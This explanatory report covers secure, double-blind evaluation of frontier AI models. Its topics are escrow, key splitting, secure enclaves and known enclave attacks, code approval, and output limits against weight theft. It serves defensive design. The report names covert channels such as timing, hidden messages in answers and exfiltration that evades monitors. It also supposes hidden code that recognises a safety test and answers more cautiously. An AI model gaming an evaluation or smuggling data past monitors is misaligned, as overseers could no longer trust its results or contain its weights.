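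### What goes into escrow

Software suppliers have long protected their customers by depositing source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. In a double-blind evaluation, however, neither party should ever receive the other's deposit, so the custodian would run the test and release only the results.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future work, a neutral intermediary of this kind, who would see the whole evaluation, verify what each party needs to know and disclose only that. Neither they nor Hurel and colleagues report a frontier developer placing its weights in escrow for testing. A developer could have done so confidentially, but the procedure below is a proposal that combines standard security methods.

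1. The evaluator finishes the test and publishes its hash before the developer finishes the model. Anyone who later sees the test can then confirm that the evaluator didn't choose the questions to suit that model.
2. The developer finishes the model and publishes a hash of the weights and inference code. This prevents it from quietly substituting a version tuned to the test if it learns something about the questions.
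3. Each party encrypts its files and deposits them with the custodian. The evaluator includes the marking rules. Other people hold the keys, so the custodian can't yet read either deposit.
4. The keyholders check that the agreed release conditions hold. These might include a start date, a machine with no network connection and a signed list of permitted outputs.
5. The custodian decrypts the files on that machine, checks them against the published hashes and runs the test.
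6. The custodian releases the permitted outputs, such as a single overall score, and deletes the readable files.

If the evaluator fixes the test early and the developer takes another six months to finish the model, the test may miss abilities that nobody had thought to ask about. The evaluator could later publish a hash of additional questions, but the developer would have to accept that these questions don't carry the same assurance.

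The parties could also deposit only the decryption key with the custodian. The developer would give the encrypted weights to the evaluator, and the custodian would release the key on the day of the test. This is simpler, because the custodian doesn't need powerful computers. But the custodian controls only when the evaluator gets access. Once the evaluator has the key, it can copy the decrypted weights.

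### Splitting a key among five holders

A single keyholder could steal the deposit or lose the key. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key into n shares so that any k of them can recover it, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it. When k is 3, it works because three points determine a quadratic curve, while infinitely many such curves pass through any two.

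Suppose any three of five holders must agree before the custodian can decrypt the weights. A real key would be a number of up to 78 digits, but let this one be 42. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. The developer picks two random numbers, here 17 and 5, and uses them to define the curve

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x² (mod 97).

The key is the value of the curve at x = 0. The five holders receive its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58. If the first three holders agree to open the deposit, they calculate

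f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 192 − 288 + 41 = −55,

which is 42 modulo 97. If only the first two cooperate, they can work out that the key is 1 + f(3), but f(3) could be any number from 0 to 96. Every possible key is still equally likely, so their two shares have told them nothing.

With this arrangement, two holders can lose their shares without locking everyone out, and a thief who steals two shares gains nothing. If each share had an independent 5% chance of theft, a thief would obtain at least three about 0.12% of the time. In practice the risks are unlikely to be independent. For example, all five holders might use the same software to store their shares, and one flaw in it could expose every share.

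The choice of holders matters as much as the mathematics. Suppose the holders are the developer, the evaluator, the custodian, a government institute and an accounting firm, and any three of them can decrypt the weights. Four of the ten possible groups of three leave out the developer, which is unlikely to accept that others could decrypt its weights without its consent.

The developer can solve this by encrypting the weights a second time with a key that only it holds. Opening the deposit then takes the developer's key and three of the five shares. The evaluator can protect its test in the same way. But either owner can then stop the evaluation by withholding its key, and a developer that expected a poor result would have a reason to do so. One remedy is to agree at the start that the custodian will announce any refusal.

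Splitting a key protects the weights only until the holders use it. After that, the complete key and the readable weights are on the custodian's machine, and anyone who controls the machine can copy both.

### Deletion and liability

After the test, the custodian can wipe the disks, and the holders can destroy their shares so that any remaining encrypted copies are useless. Neither step proves that nobody made a readable copy during the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords and other credentials that expire automatically, checklists for ending access, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. These measures would also suit a custodian, but the developer would still have to trust that the final deletion took place.

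Deleting everything immediately also makes a disputed score impossible to check. If the developer claims that the custodian ran the model incorrectly, someone has to run it again. The custodian could keep the encrypted deposits for a fixed appeal period, during which the holders keep their shares, and delete them when it ends. A longer period exposes the deposits to theft for longer.

A contract can state who pays for a leak, but collecting the money may be difficult. A small nonprofit custodian couldn't repay the cost of training a leading model, so it would need insurance or a government guarantee. The custodian would also dispute the cause of the leak, since the thief may have taken the developer's own copy of the weights. The developer could make tiny, harmless changes to the deposited copy so that investigators could recognise it later, but it would then have to publish the hash of the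 altered file. Even then, investigators might never get a copy to examine if the thief used the weights privately.

The evaluator has the same difficulty proving who leaked its questions. Compensation could at least pay for new ones, but that wouldn't undo the harm if the leaked questions contained dangerous information. Hurel and colleagues also propose legal protection for outside researchers who act in good faith. An escrow contract would have to specify whether that protection covers a custodian who releases the weights through an honest mistake.

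### Objections to a custodian

The most obvious objection to using a custodian is that it creates a new target. A thief who broke into a custodian serving several developers might get all their models, as well as the tests that governments use to look for dangerous abilities.

A report by Hurel and colleagues helps to show how serious this is. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The report covers evaluators but not custodians, though a custodian would need several of the kinds of access it rates. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access.

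| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending questions and reading answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals, including weights | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Using the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

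A custodian would read the weights and control the computers, so it would get a high rating in every column. Hurel and colleagues describe access to the computers as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. They call their ratings indicative because little public information exists about real incidents.

Under their recommendations, a custodian could give each employee only the access needed for one task, require physical security keys and set every permission to expire. It could also hold one deposit at a time and delete it before accepting the next. These measures reduce what a thief could take in a single attack, but keeping a second copy of the weights is still less safe than having none. Secure enclaves are meant to avoid that risk by using hardware in place of the custodian. Cryptographic methods such as those in TRUCE can also remove the need for a custodian, but they require much more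 computation.

Developers or governments could also gain influence over the custodian. Bucknall and colleagues warn that an intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased, and the organisations best able to fund one also have the most interest in the results. ARC Prize faces a similar problem because it accepts donations from AI companies. It publishes the names of its donors, gives donors no special access to its secret tasks and excludes staff from decisions about companies in which they have a personal interest. An outside academic panel reviews its methods but doesn't check every result. A custodian could adopt the same rules and give key shares to organisations with opposing interests.

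A government institute could serve as custodian. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, so it already works with developers. But it is also an evaluator with its own tests, and a foreign company might not want to give its weights to the British government.

Developers may object most strongly to losing control. Bucknall and colleagues expect this objection to make an intermediary politically difficult, even though the idea needs no new technology. But developers already depend on other companies' computers. Anthropic, for example, offers Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud company could be a more credible custodian than a new nonprofit because it already has the computers and security staff. However, all three companies also develop AI models, so they have a reason to look at a competitor's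 weights or at a test their own models will have to take.

The custodian would also need technical help. Commercial models run on large groups of specialised chips with software that the developer's engineers know best. If the model crashes during the test, those engineers may have to repair it on a machine that contains the questions. The custodian can reduce this risk by rehearsing the whole evaluation with questions that aren't secret and loading the secret test only when everything works. If the model still fails during the real test, the custodian has to remove the questions before letting the engineers in, or accept that they may see some of them.

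## How a secure enclave shields both inputs, and where it fails

A custodian has to hold readable copies of both secrets while the test runs. A secure enclave gives that job to a processor. The enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so whoever runs the machine can't read what is inside, even with full control of its operating system. The developer sends in the weights, the evaluator sends in the questions, and only the agreed results come out.

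Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs its own operating system on part of a physical one. Protecting a whole machine eased the memory limits that had made it hard to run AI models in enclaves (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, *Attestable Audits*, 2025).

### From a key in the chip to an encrypted upload

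The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Intel's TDX uses more steps. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how one small Intel program signs statements about the enclave, a second program certifies the first with a key derived from the chip, and Intel certifies that key.

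The chip also creates a separate key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An operator who inspects the memory or the disk should therefore find only scrambled data.

Encryption doesn't stop the software inside the enclave from sending the questions to someone. Both parties need to know which software is running, so the machine records it during start-up. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test. These hashes are the enclave's measurements. In TDX, some of them go into registers that software can add to but never overwrite. If a register holds the value r and the next component has the hash h, the new value is

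r′ = H(r ‖ h),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Anyone who has the right components, in the right order, can calculate what the final value should be. A program that loads later can't restore an earlier value to hide its presence.

The enclave can then produce an attestation report, a signed statement that contains the measurements and the firmware's security version numbers. A dishonest operator could save a report from an honest machine and present it again later, and its signature would still be valid. Each party therefore sends the enclave a nonce, a random number used only once, and accepts only a report that contains it.

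The operator could also pass on a fresh report from an honest enclave while receiving the uploads on another machine. To prevent this, the enclave generates a session key pair when it starts and includes the public key in the report. The private key never leaves the enclave, so only the enclave can decrypt files that the parties encrypt with the public key. TDX reports have a 64-byte field for such data, enough for a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash of the public key.

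The developer and the evaluator each check the certificates, the nonce and every measurement, and reject firmware older than the minimum version they accept. The developer encrypts and uploads the weights only after its own checks pass, and the evaluator does the same with the questions. Attesting a processor and a graphics chip together took about 1.2 seconds in *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which had to skip part of the verification because its hardware was pre-production.

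### How a measurement identifies the software

If the developer supplies both the test program and its expected measurement (a hash of the program), a match shows the evaluator that nobody has changed the program since the hash was computed, but not what the program does.

The evaluator can learn more from the source code, the readable text that a compiler turns into the program. But compiling the same source twice often produces files with different hashes, because the compiler may include the time or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so the evaluator can read the public source, compile it, and compare the hash of the result with the one in the report. If they match, the enclave is running the code that the evaluator read.

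Trask and colleagues point out that one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program, since all honest rebuilders get the same hash. Someone still has to read the source carefully, because a program can match its source and be unsafe. If it allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the code. Schambach and colleagues found a similar danger in Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, where administrators can open a session with full privileges inside a protected virtual machine. Their design releases decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and it blocks attempts to copy the machine's memory.

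Reproducible builds also require public source code, which isn't available for every layer. Rezabek and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure cloud once used a closed-source program between the virtual machine and the host. Azure users could obtain a measurement but couldn't compile the program to find out what the measurement stood for.

### From one user to two

Manufacturers designed enclaves for a customer who rents a computer from a cloud company and doesn't want the company to see the data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes three separate roles, in which the cloud company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it and the customer controls the data. Trask and colleagues divide the customer's guarantee into privacy, meaning the cloud company can't see the data, and veracity, meaning the company can't run a different program and return false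 results.

The two customers in a double-blind evaluation also need protection from each other. They can get it if both check the same report and agree to what the software does with their data. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both check the measurements before sending their numbers, and neither can change the program afterward, so they don't have to trust each other.

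In an evaluation, the weights and the questions take the place of the bank balances. The only extra power held by the party that starts the enclave is the ability to switch it off. Enclaves don't protect against this, because whoever controls a computer can always deny a program the resources it needs. A developer hosting the test could stop it and blame a fault, so the parties should agree in advance to publicly report any interruption.

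The millionaires can read the whole program, but in a model evaluation the developer may want to hide its inference code and the evaluator may want to hide its marking rules. The next section covers how the developer and evaluator can approve code they can't fully read.

### What a graphics processor adds

An ordinary processor (CPU) can run a language model inside an enclave, but slowly. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. It produced 1.84 tokens a second in an Amazon enclave, while an uncompressed version produced 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. At those speeds, answering the evaluator's 1,000 questions with 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours in the enclave and about 17 minutes on the GPU.

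Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches their price for a CPU without an enclave. At their price for an enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of GPU inference. Even so, the 1,000 answers would cost only about $12. Speed and memory are greater obstacles, because a leading model is far larger than the one they tested.

NVIDIA's H100, H200 and Blackwell GPUs have an enclave mode. In this mode, the protected area spans the GPU and a virtual machine on the CPU. The GPU has its own identity key and signs its own report. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, checks the certificates for revocation, and compares the report's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

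An operator could tap the connection that carries data between the two chips inside the server, so the sending chip encrypts the data and places it in a shared area of ordinary memory. The receiving chip then copies and decrypts it. Calculations within the GPU run at close to full speed, so most of the delay comes from this encrypted connection. The total delay depends on how often the two chips have to communicate.

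*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports timings from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank that ran GLM-5.1 on eight H200 GPUs. GLM-5.1 has about 744 billion weights, so the trial is more realistic than one with a small model. Pour Demain also attached vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform Pour Demain used, so they have a commercial interest in low timings.

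| Setup | Time without enclave | Time with enclave | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Instructions sent one at a time, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Instructions sent one at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The times in seconds seem to come from a second model that McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name. They give a range of 33–38% for GLM-5.1 with the tool, but in their results they label only the 33% figure as GLM-5.1.

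Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions. In ordinary inference, the software records the whole sequence once, and the CPU then triggers the recording with a single instruction per token. The vllm-lens tool has to run its own code between the model's layers, which a recording would skip, so the CPU must send each instruction separately over the encrypted connection. Sending them separately accounts for nearly all the overhead, as the middle row shows, and the tool itself adds little. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recordings for layers the evaluator doesn't need to examine.

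In the table, reading activations takes about 3.5 times as long as ordinary inference even without an enclave, and the enclave adds 38% to that time.

Schambach and colleagues got worse results for ordinary inference. With Llama 3.1 8B on one H200, the enclave made the wait between tokens 35% to 74% longer. A small model spends less time calculating between transfers, so the encrypted connection takes up a larger share of the total time. The slowdown generally shrank as the server handled more requests at once, so an evaluator can reduce it by submitting many questions together. Trask and colleagues, citing a 2023 post by NVIDIA, claim an overhead below 5%. That figure is plausible for a large, busy model but too low for the setups that Schambach and colleagues measured. Intel and AMD have designed faster encrypted connections, but Schambach and colleagues report that NVIDIA's enclave mode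 doesn't support them yet.

### Attacks that need access to the server

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams broke server enclaves with cheap equipment. The four attacks in the table all require physical access to the server.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with older DDR4 memory | Physical access to the memory connection | Keys that sign attestation reports |
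| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access to the motherboard | Contents of protected memory, and Intel's attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Control of the operating system and physical access | Intel's attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD enclave |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Protected memory, because the processor accepted outdated data as current |

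KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, put the cost of the device at under 50 euros. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the Battering RAM and WireTap devices at $50 to $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their attack for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, and their paper *TEE.fail* (2026) says earlier researchers had put the cost of this kind of attack at around $170,000. The Hacker News reported DDRop, the most recent of the four attacks, in September 2026 in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*.

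In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false reports for software running without protection, and present an NVIDIA GPU report from a different computer as their own. If an evaluation ran on a machine compromised this way, the developer and the evaluator would see correct measurements, a fresh nonce and valid signatures, and would upload the weights and the questions to a computer that the attacker could read.

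The weakness comes partly from Intel's decision to protect more memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that an earlier version of SGX used stronger encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption to protect up to a terabyte, and large AI models need the extra space. Intel has said it can't fix the encryption hardware in existing processors with an update.

The manufacturers respond that they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel called WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope and did not plan to assign a vulnerability number. It said that an optional integrity feature in newer processors can give extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also planned no fixes, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus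 Interposition* (2025).

This position is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers and other tenants, since a large data centre has guards and locked rooms. It is less reassuring to an evaluator who chose an enclave to avoid trusting the operator. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees, but TEE.fail shows that an operator willing to tamper with its own server can break them without the manufacturer's help.

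Attestation also doesn't reveal where a machine is. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding evidence from a second security chip, certified by the cloud company, so that users can confirm the enclave is in one of the company's data centres. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure buildings. Either measure would stop a stranger from passing off their own machine as part of a reputable cloud, but both rely on the cloud company to be honest.

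### Flaws in software and closed firmware

Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used software alone to read and change memory protected by AMD's SEV-SNP and to forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, a malicious cloud host could do this with a 100% success rate and without running any code inside the victim's virtual machine. AMD's bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, appears to cover the same flaw, which it traces to a missing check in the firmware of AMD's security processor. The bulletin lists released and planned fixes. It mentions only a risk to the virtual machine's integrity, whereas Schlüter and colleagues report that they could also read its memory.

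Intel's TDX has had comparable flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 review by Google, with Intel's help. One flaw let the host take over a protected virtual machine completely. Four others could leak confidential memory from the TDX module, the Intel software that manages the protected machines. Intel has fixed all five, and the reviewers found no sign that anyone had used them against Google's customers.

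The version they reviewed had 34,862 more lines of code than the first, largely to support new features such as moving a running virtual machine from one server to another. All of this code is part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the enclave's guarantees to hold. Moving between servers is of little use in an evaluation that lasts a few hours, but the evaluator still has to trust the code that supports it.

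When a manufacturer fixes a flaw, it raises the security version number in later attestation reports, which lets both parties reject machines that lack the fix. This check works only for flaws the manufacturer knows about and can repair. It wouldn't have helped against TEE.fail, because the compromised machine was fully up to date.

Outsiders also can't inspect everything. Swidowski and colleagues had no access to the source code of MCHECK, the Intel component that checks whether a processor's configuration is safe, and describe it as complex and undocumented. Trask and colleagues accept that the lowest layers are closed, but argue that this is tolerable because every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't change it to target one victim. Shared firmware gives some protection against a deliberate trap for one evaluation, but none against a mistake that affects everyone. The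 argument also holds only if an operator can't tamper with the firmware. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes research in which an attacker with physical access could potentially run their own code on the security processor. AMD considered this attack outside what it promises to prevent too, but released fixes anyway.

### What an operator can observe from outside

A side channel is an observable effect of a computation, such as its timing or the memory addresses it uses, that reveals something about the data. Encrypting memory hides its contents but not which addresses a program accesses.

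A secret test set is first at risk in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the fragments a model can process. The tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in fixed tables, so the sequence of memory locations it reads depends on the words. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, TDXRay, that reconstructed prompts from this sequence on Intel TDX. The reconstructions were more than 90% similar to the originals, even though the memory remained encrypted. The attacker needed control of the host's software but didn't have to physically open the server.

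A reconstruction of that quality would reveal most of a test. The experiments on paraphrased questions suggest that a developer could benefit from training on the test without having its exact wording. The weights are less exposed to this kind of observation because a model's calculations follow much the same pattern whatever the text.

Programmers can hide the visits by making every lookup appear random, but this slows the program. Lee and colleagues found that a standard method made the tokenizer about 19 times slower and users wait about three times as long for the first token. Their method prepares several shuffled copies of the tables in advance and splits long prompts into pieces, so the CPU can process one piece while the GPU works on another. It added no measurable delay for prompts of realistic length on most of the models they tested, the largest of which had 12 billion weights.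 Each prompt's length remains visible, though an evaluator could add padding to hide it.

Manufacturers largely leave this problem to software developers. AMD's *TDXRay* classifies the techniques as already known and out of scope, and recommends software whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret data. Swidowski and colleagues also left attacks based on memory access patterns out of their review. An evaluator therefore needs to ask whether the tokenizer is protected against these attacks, because a valid attestation report is no evidence that it is.

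Some information about the developer's model leaks too. An encrypted upload is about as large as the original file, so an operator who measures it can estimate how many weights the model has. McCann-Sayles and Verma say such details can be highly sensitive. The developer can pad the upload to hide the model's size, but the transfer then takes longer.

### When the developer owns the cloud

Because of the physical attacks, it matters who runs the machine. The table shows what each possible operator could gain by tampering with it.

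| Operator | Secret most at risk |
|---|---|
| Cloud company with no stake in the result | Either, if a rogue employee or an intruder gets in |
| The developer | The test |
| The evaluator | The weights |
| A competitor of the developer | The weights, and the test if the competitor's models will take it too |

Google develops Gemini and also runs a large cloud, where it held its first double-blind trial. When a developer owns the cloud, the party that wants to see the questions physically controls the computer that holds them, and the separation of roles that Schneier on Security describes no longer exists. The evaluator bears almost all the risk, because the developer already has its own weights. Amazon's Nitro enclaves could combine even more roles. Schnabl and colleagues point out that users have to trust Amazon as the hardware vendor, so if Amazon tested its own model there, it would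 run the machine, secure it and own one of the two secrets.

Proof of the machine's location doesn't solve this. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the data centre is a disinterested third party and that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and revenue from an attack than it could gain. A developer isn't disinterested when its own model is being tested. It would still risk its whole cloud business for a benchmark, which is a strong deterrent if someone is likely to find out. But physical tampering may not show up in any attestation report, so outsiders might never learn of it.

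Even in the developer's cloud, a working enclave protects the evaluator from accidents like the one that contaminated Aquila2, because no readable log of the questions exists outside it. Someone would have to attack the enclave deliberately to get the questions. This is more protection than a no-logging promise offers, and it may be enough for a routine test.

For a higher-stakes test, the parties could use another company's cloud, though the developer's competitors run most of the large ones. They could also rent space in a data centre whose operator has no stake in AI, buy a server from an ordinary supplier and have representatives of both sides watch it throughout the test. This brings back some of the burden of using a custodian, but the witnesses only have to guard a closed server and never handle readable secrets. They would also have to make sure that nobody controls the host's software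 remotely, since the Fabricked and TDXRay attacks don't require physical access.

### What one break costs

A false attestation report can expose both the model weights and the tests, because the developer and the evaluator rely on the same report. It also makes the score unreliable, since an attacker who controls the software can return any number. A thief who steals only an attestation key can impersonate enclaves from then on, but can't use it to decrypt earlier uploads, which were encrypted with separate session keys.

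Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on different manufacturers' enclaves so that people can choose which result to trust. They note that this makes the score more reliable but the secrets less safe, because a single broken enclave can leak them. If each of three kinds of enclave had an independent 5% chance of being broken, an attacker would have about a 0.01% chance of being able to forge all three results, but a 14% chance of being able to read the weights and questions on at least one machine. The risks are not really independent, since TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD.

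The evaluator can limit its loss if the enclave is breached by sending only part of the test. If it sends 200 of 1,000 questions, the other 800 stay secret, but the typical error from chance on a score of 60% rises from about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The developer can't do the same, because the model needs all its weights to run, and fixing the enclave's flaw afterwards doesn't recover a stolen copy.

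## Approving hidden code and limiting what leaves the enclave

Attestation lets both parties check which program an enclave is running, but the developer may want to hide its inference code, and the evaluator may want to hide its marking code. Hidden inference code could send the questions to the developer. Hidden marking code runs on the same machine as the weights, so it could send the weights to the evaluator.

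Some designs avoid the problem by hiding less. ManaTEE, as described on TikTok's developer site, keeps the model secret but runs standard benchmarks with a script that both sides can read. Schnabl and colleagues assume that auditors show their code and data only to regulators, so a regulator could vouch for the code. This brings back a trusted third party, although the regulator never holds the weights. If neither side will show its code to anyone, they need a way to limit what hidden code can do.

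### Mock models and mock tests

The evaluator has to write code for a model it has never used. PySyft, OpenMined's software for running code on data that the code's author can't see, handles this with mock assets. The developer uploads a fake model that takes the same inputs and returns the same kind of output as the real one, and the evaluator uploads a fake test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes mocks for a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had the same interfaces as the originals but entirely invented content. Trask and colleagues later made the step optional, since a developer whose model has a standard text interface can name the standard instead.

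Suppose the evaluator's questions are multiple choice. Its mock test might contain five questions about cookery in the same file format, and the mock model might always answer "B". Before anything secret enters the enclave, the evaluator can use these mocks to check whether its marking code crashes. A mock won't reveal every fault. The real model may write three paragraphs before choosing an option, and the marking code may then count correct answers as wrong. An old public model would make a better mock than one that always answers "B", because its answers vary in length and layout.

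### Approval by both sides

The 2024 pilot went through these steps:

1. A researcher writes the evaluation code against the mocks and submits it with policies on which assets it may use, when it may run and who receives the results.
2. Each organisation reviews the code and the policies separately. It can also check the enclave's attestation for itself.
3. Both organisations sign. As Beers and Toner stress, either could refuse any computation.
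4. The weights and questions travel to the enclave over encrypted connections. The code runs, and the results go to the authorised recipients.
5. The enclave shuts down and deletes whatever remains in it.

A shared log lets both sides check every action. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues published in 2026, the parties upload their secrets along with the code, and PySyft runs nothing until both have approved. The order in the 2024 procedure is more cautious, because the parties upload their secrets only after the code has been reviewed.

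After the shutdown, no one can run more code on the same copies of the weights and questions. During the run, the policies have to set the limits. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes a policy that lets code run only once and shows how to write one that allows an agreed number of repeats. A stricter policy could release only aggregate results, or set a "privacy budget" that limits how much the results may reveal in total. PySyft doesn't include these stricter policies by default, so the parties would have to write and review them too.

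Dual approval depends on how well each side reviews the code. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, draws on interviews and workshops with AI companies, auditors and researchers between 2021 and 2023. Most of the difficulty was organisational. People struggled to interpret low-level security guarantees, and it was unclear how the software would enforce the policies. The designer's prototypes gave each side a vote on every submission and included a simplified view for approvers who don't read code. Managers can use that view to understand an evaluation's purpose, but not to spot a harmful line of code.

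Earlier PySyft versions gave reviewers little protection if they missed such a line. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, reports that versions up to 0.9.5 didn't check submitted code for dangerous operations such as opening files or running commands. After approval, the code ran inside the server's process without proper isolation. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-546* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. An attacker would still have had to get the code past both reviewers, which is easier when one of them can't see all of it. Google's trial used a 0.10 release, outside the affected range.

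### Redacted code and the allow-list

Trask and colleagues base their answer to hidden code on the fact that large programs consist of small operations. A model's inference code may be secret as a whole, but it mostly multiplies, adds and rearranges tables of numbers. Software libraries such as PyTorch and JAX supply these operations, and anyone can read their source code. The secret part is the developer's choice and ordering of the operations.

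The developer can black out the sensitive parts of its code if those parts use only operations on an agreed list. The list includes addition and matrix multiplication, and excludes anything that opens a network connection or writes data where another program might send it out. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden lines against the list, and the enclave attests to the result. The evaluator reads the remaining code and learns that the hidden lines contain only listed operations. The evaluator can black out parts of its own marking code on the same terms.

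The argument is that if no single operation can send data out, no combination of them can either. This holds for network connections and files, as long as someone has checked every listed operation properly. These libraries also contain functions for saving and loading files, and some common weight file formats can run code when opened, so the parties need to restrict file formats as well as operations. The method also fails if a developer relies on private operations that outsiders can't inspect, as Google did in its trial.

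Code that uses only operations on the list can still leak test questions through timing. Multiplying larger tables takes longer, so code that only multiplies could signal a 1 with a slow answer and a 0 with a fast one. The machine's operator could read the message by watching its activity. English text compresses to around one bit per character, so at one bit a second, a two-hour evaluation could leak about nine questions of 800 characters each. If the developer also owns the cloud, the evaluator should require every question to take the same fixed time, which slows the test.

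An allow-list also can't show what the hidden code is for. Code made entirely of harmless operations could recognise the style of a safety test and switch to more cautious answers. It could also hide information in the answers, which have to leave the enclave if the evaluator wants to read them.

The parties can add a barrier that doesn't depend on reading code. Trask and colleagues call for an operating system with the screen, keyboard and remote login disabled, and applications that can't send messages freely. *INTCC* (2026) describes a framework that blocks data from leaving through the screen, files or the network, and evaluates it with commands that try to print secret numbers, save them to a file and send them in a web request. Blocking these routes protects both sides even if the reviewers miss something, but the enclave must still release the approved results.

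### Why a size limit protects only the weights

The evaluator's 1,000 questions, at about 800 characters each, take up 0.8 megabytes. A small model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, or 20,000 times as much. If the enclave can release no more than 1 megabyte, nobody can get the weights out through its results, whatever the hidden code does. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that this protection is so strong because a thief can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from a data centre if only 10 gigabytes left it.

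The limit needs a safety margin, because a thief may accept a smaller, lower-quality copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how far an attacker can shrink a model before stealing it, and recommends strict limits on uploads. The margin in this example is ample, since even at one bit per weight the model would take up a gigabyte, 1,000 times the limit. The limit also has to cover all evaluations together, because 16,000 runs at 1 megabyte each could leak the full 16 gigabytes.

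Some companies, including Anthropic, already use limits of this kind in data centres, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of rules for protecting valuable models, calls for hardware that caps the rate of outgoing data based on the model's size. The cap works even if every attempt to detect weight theft fails. The standard suggests staying under the cap by aggregating results before they leave or by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, but an evaluator looking for deception may particularly want to read that reasoning.

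The same 1-megabyte limit does not protect the test questions, since all 1,000 fit within it uncompressed. Good compression would shrink them to about 100 kilobytes. The developer's inference code might also fit within the limit, and a description of the model's architecture certainly would.

Small leaks are also hard to stop by monitoring. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a method that checks whether a server's answers are the ones its model should have produced, so that hidden messages show up as deviations. Some attacks that carried a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 answers. At 200 tokens per answer and 0.03 bits per token, 250 answers carry 1,500 bits, which is negligible next to 16 gigabytes but could hold about two compressed test questions.

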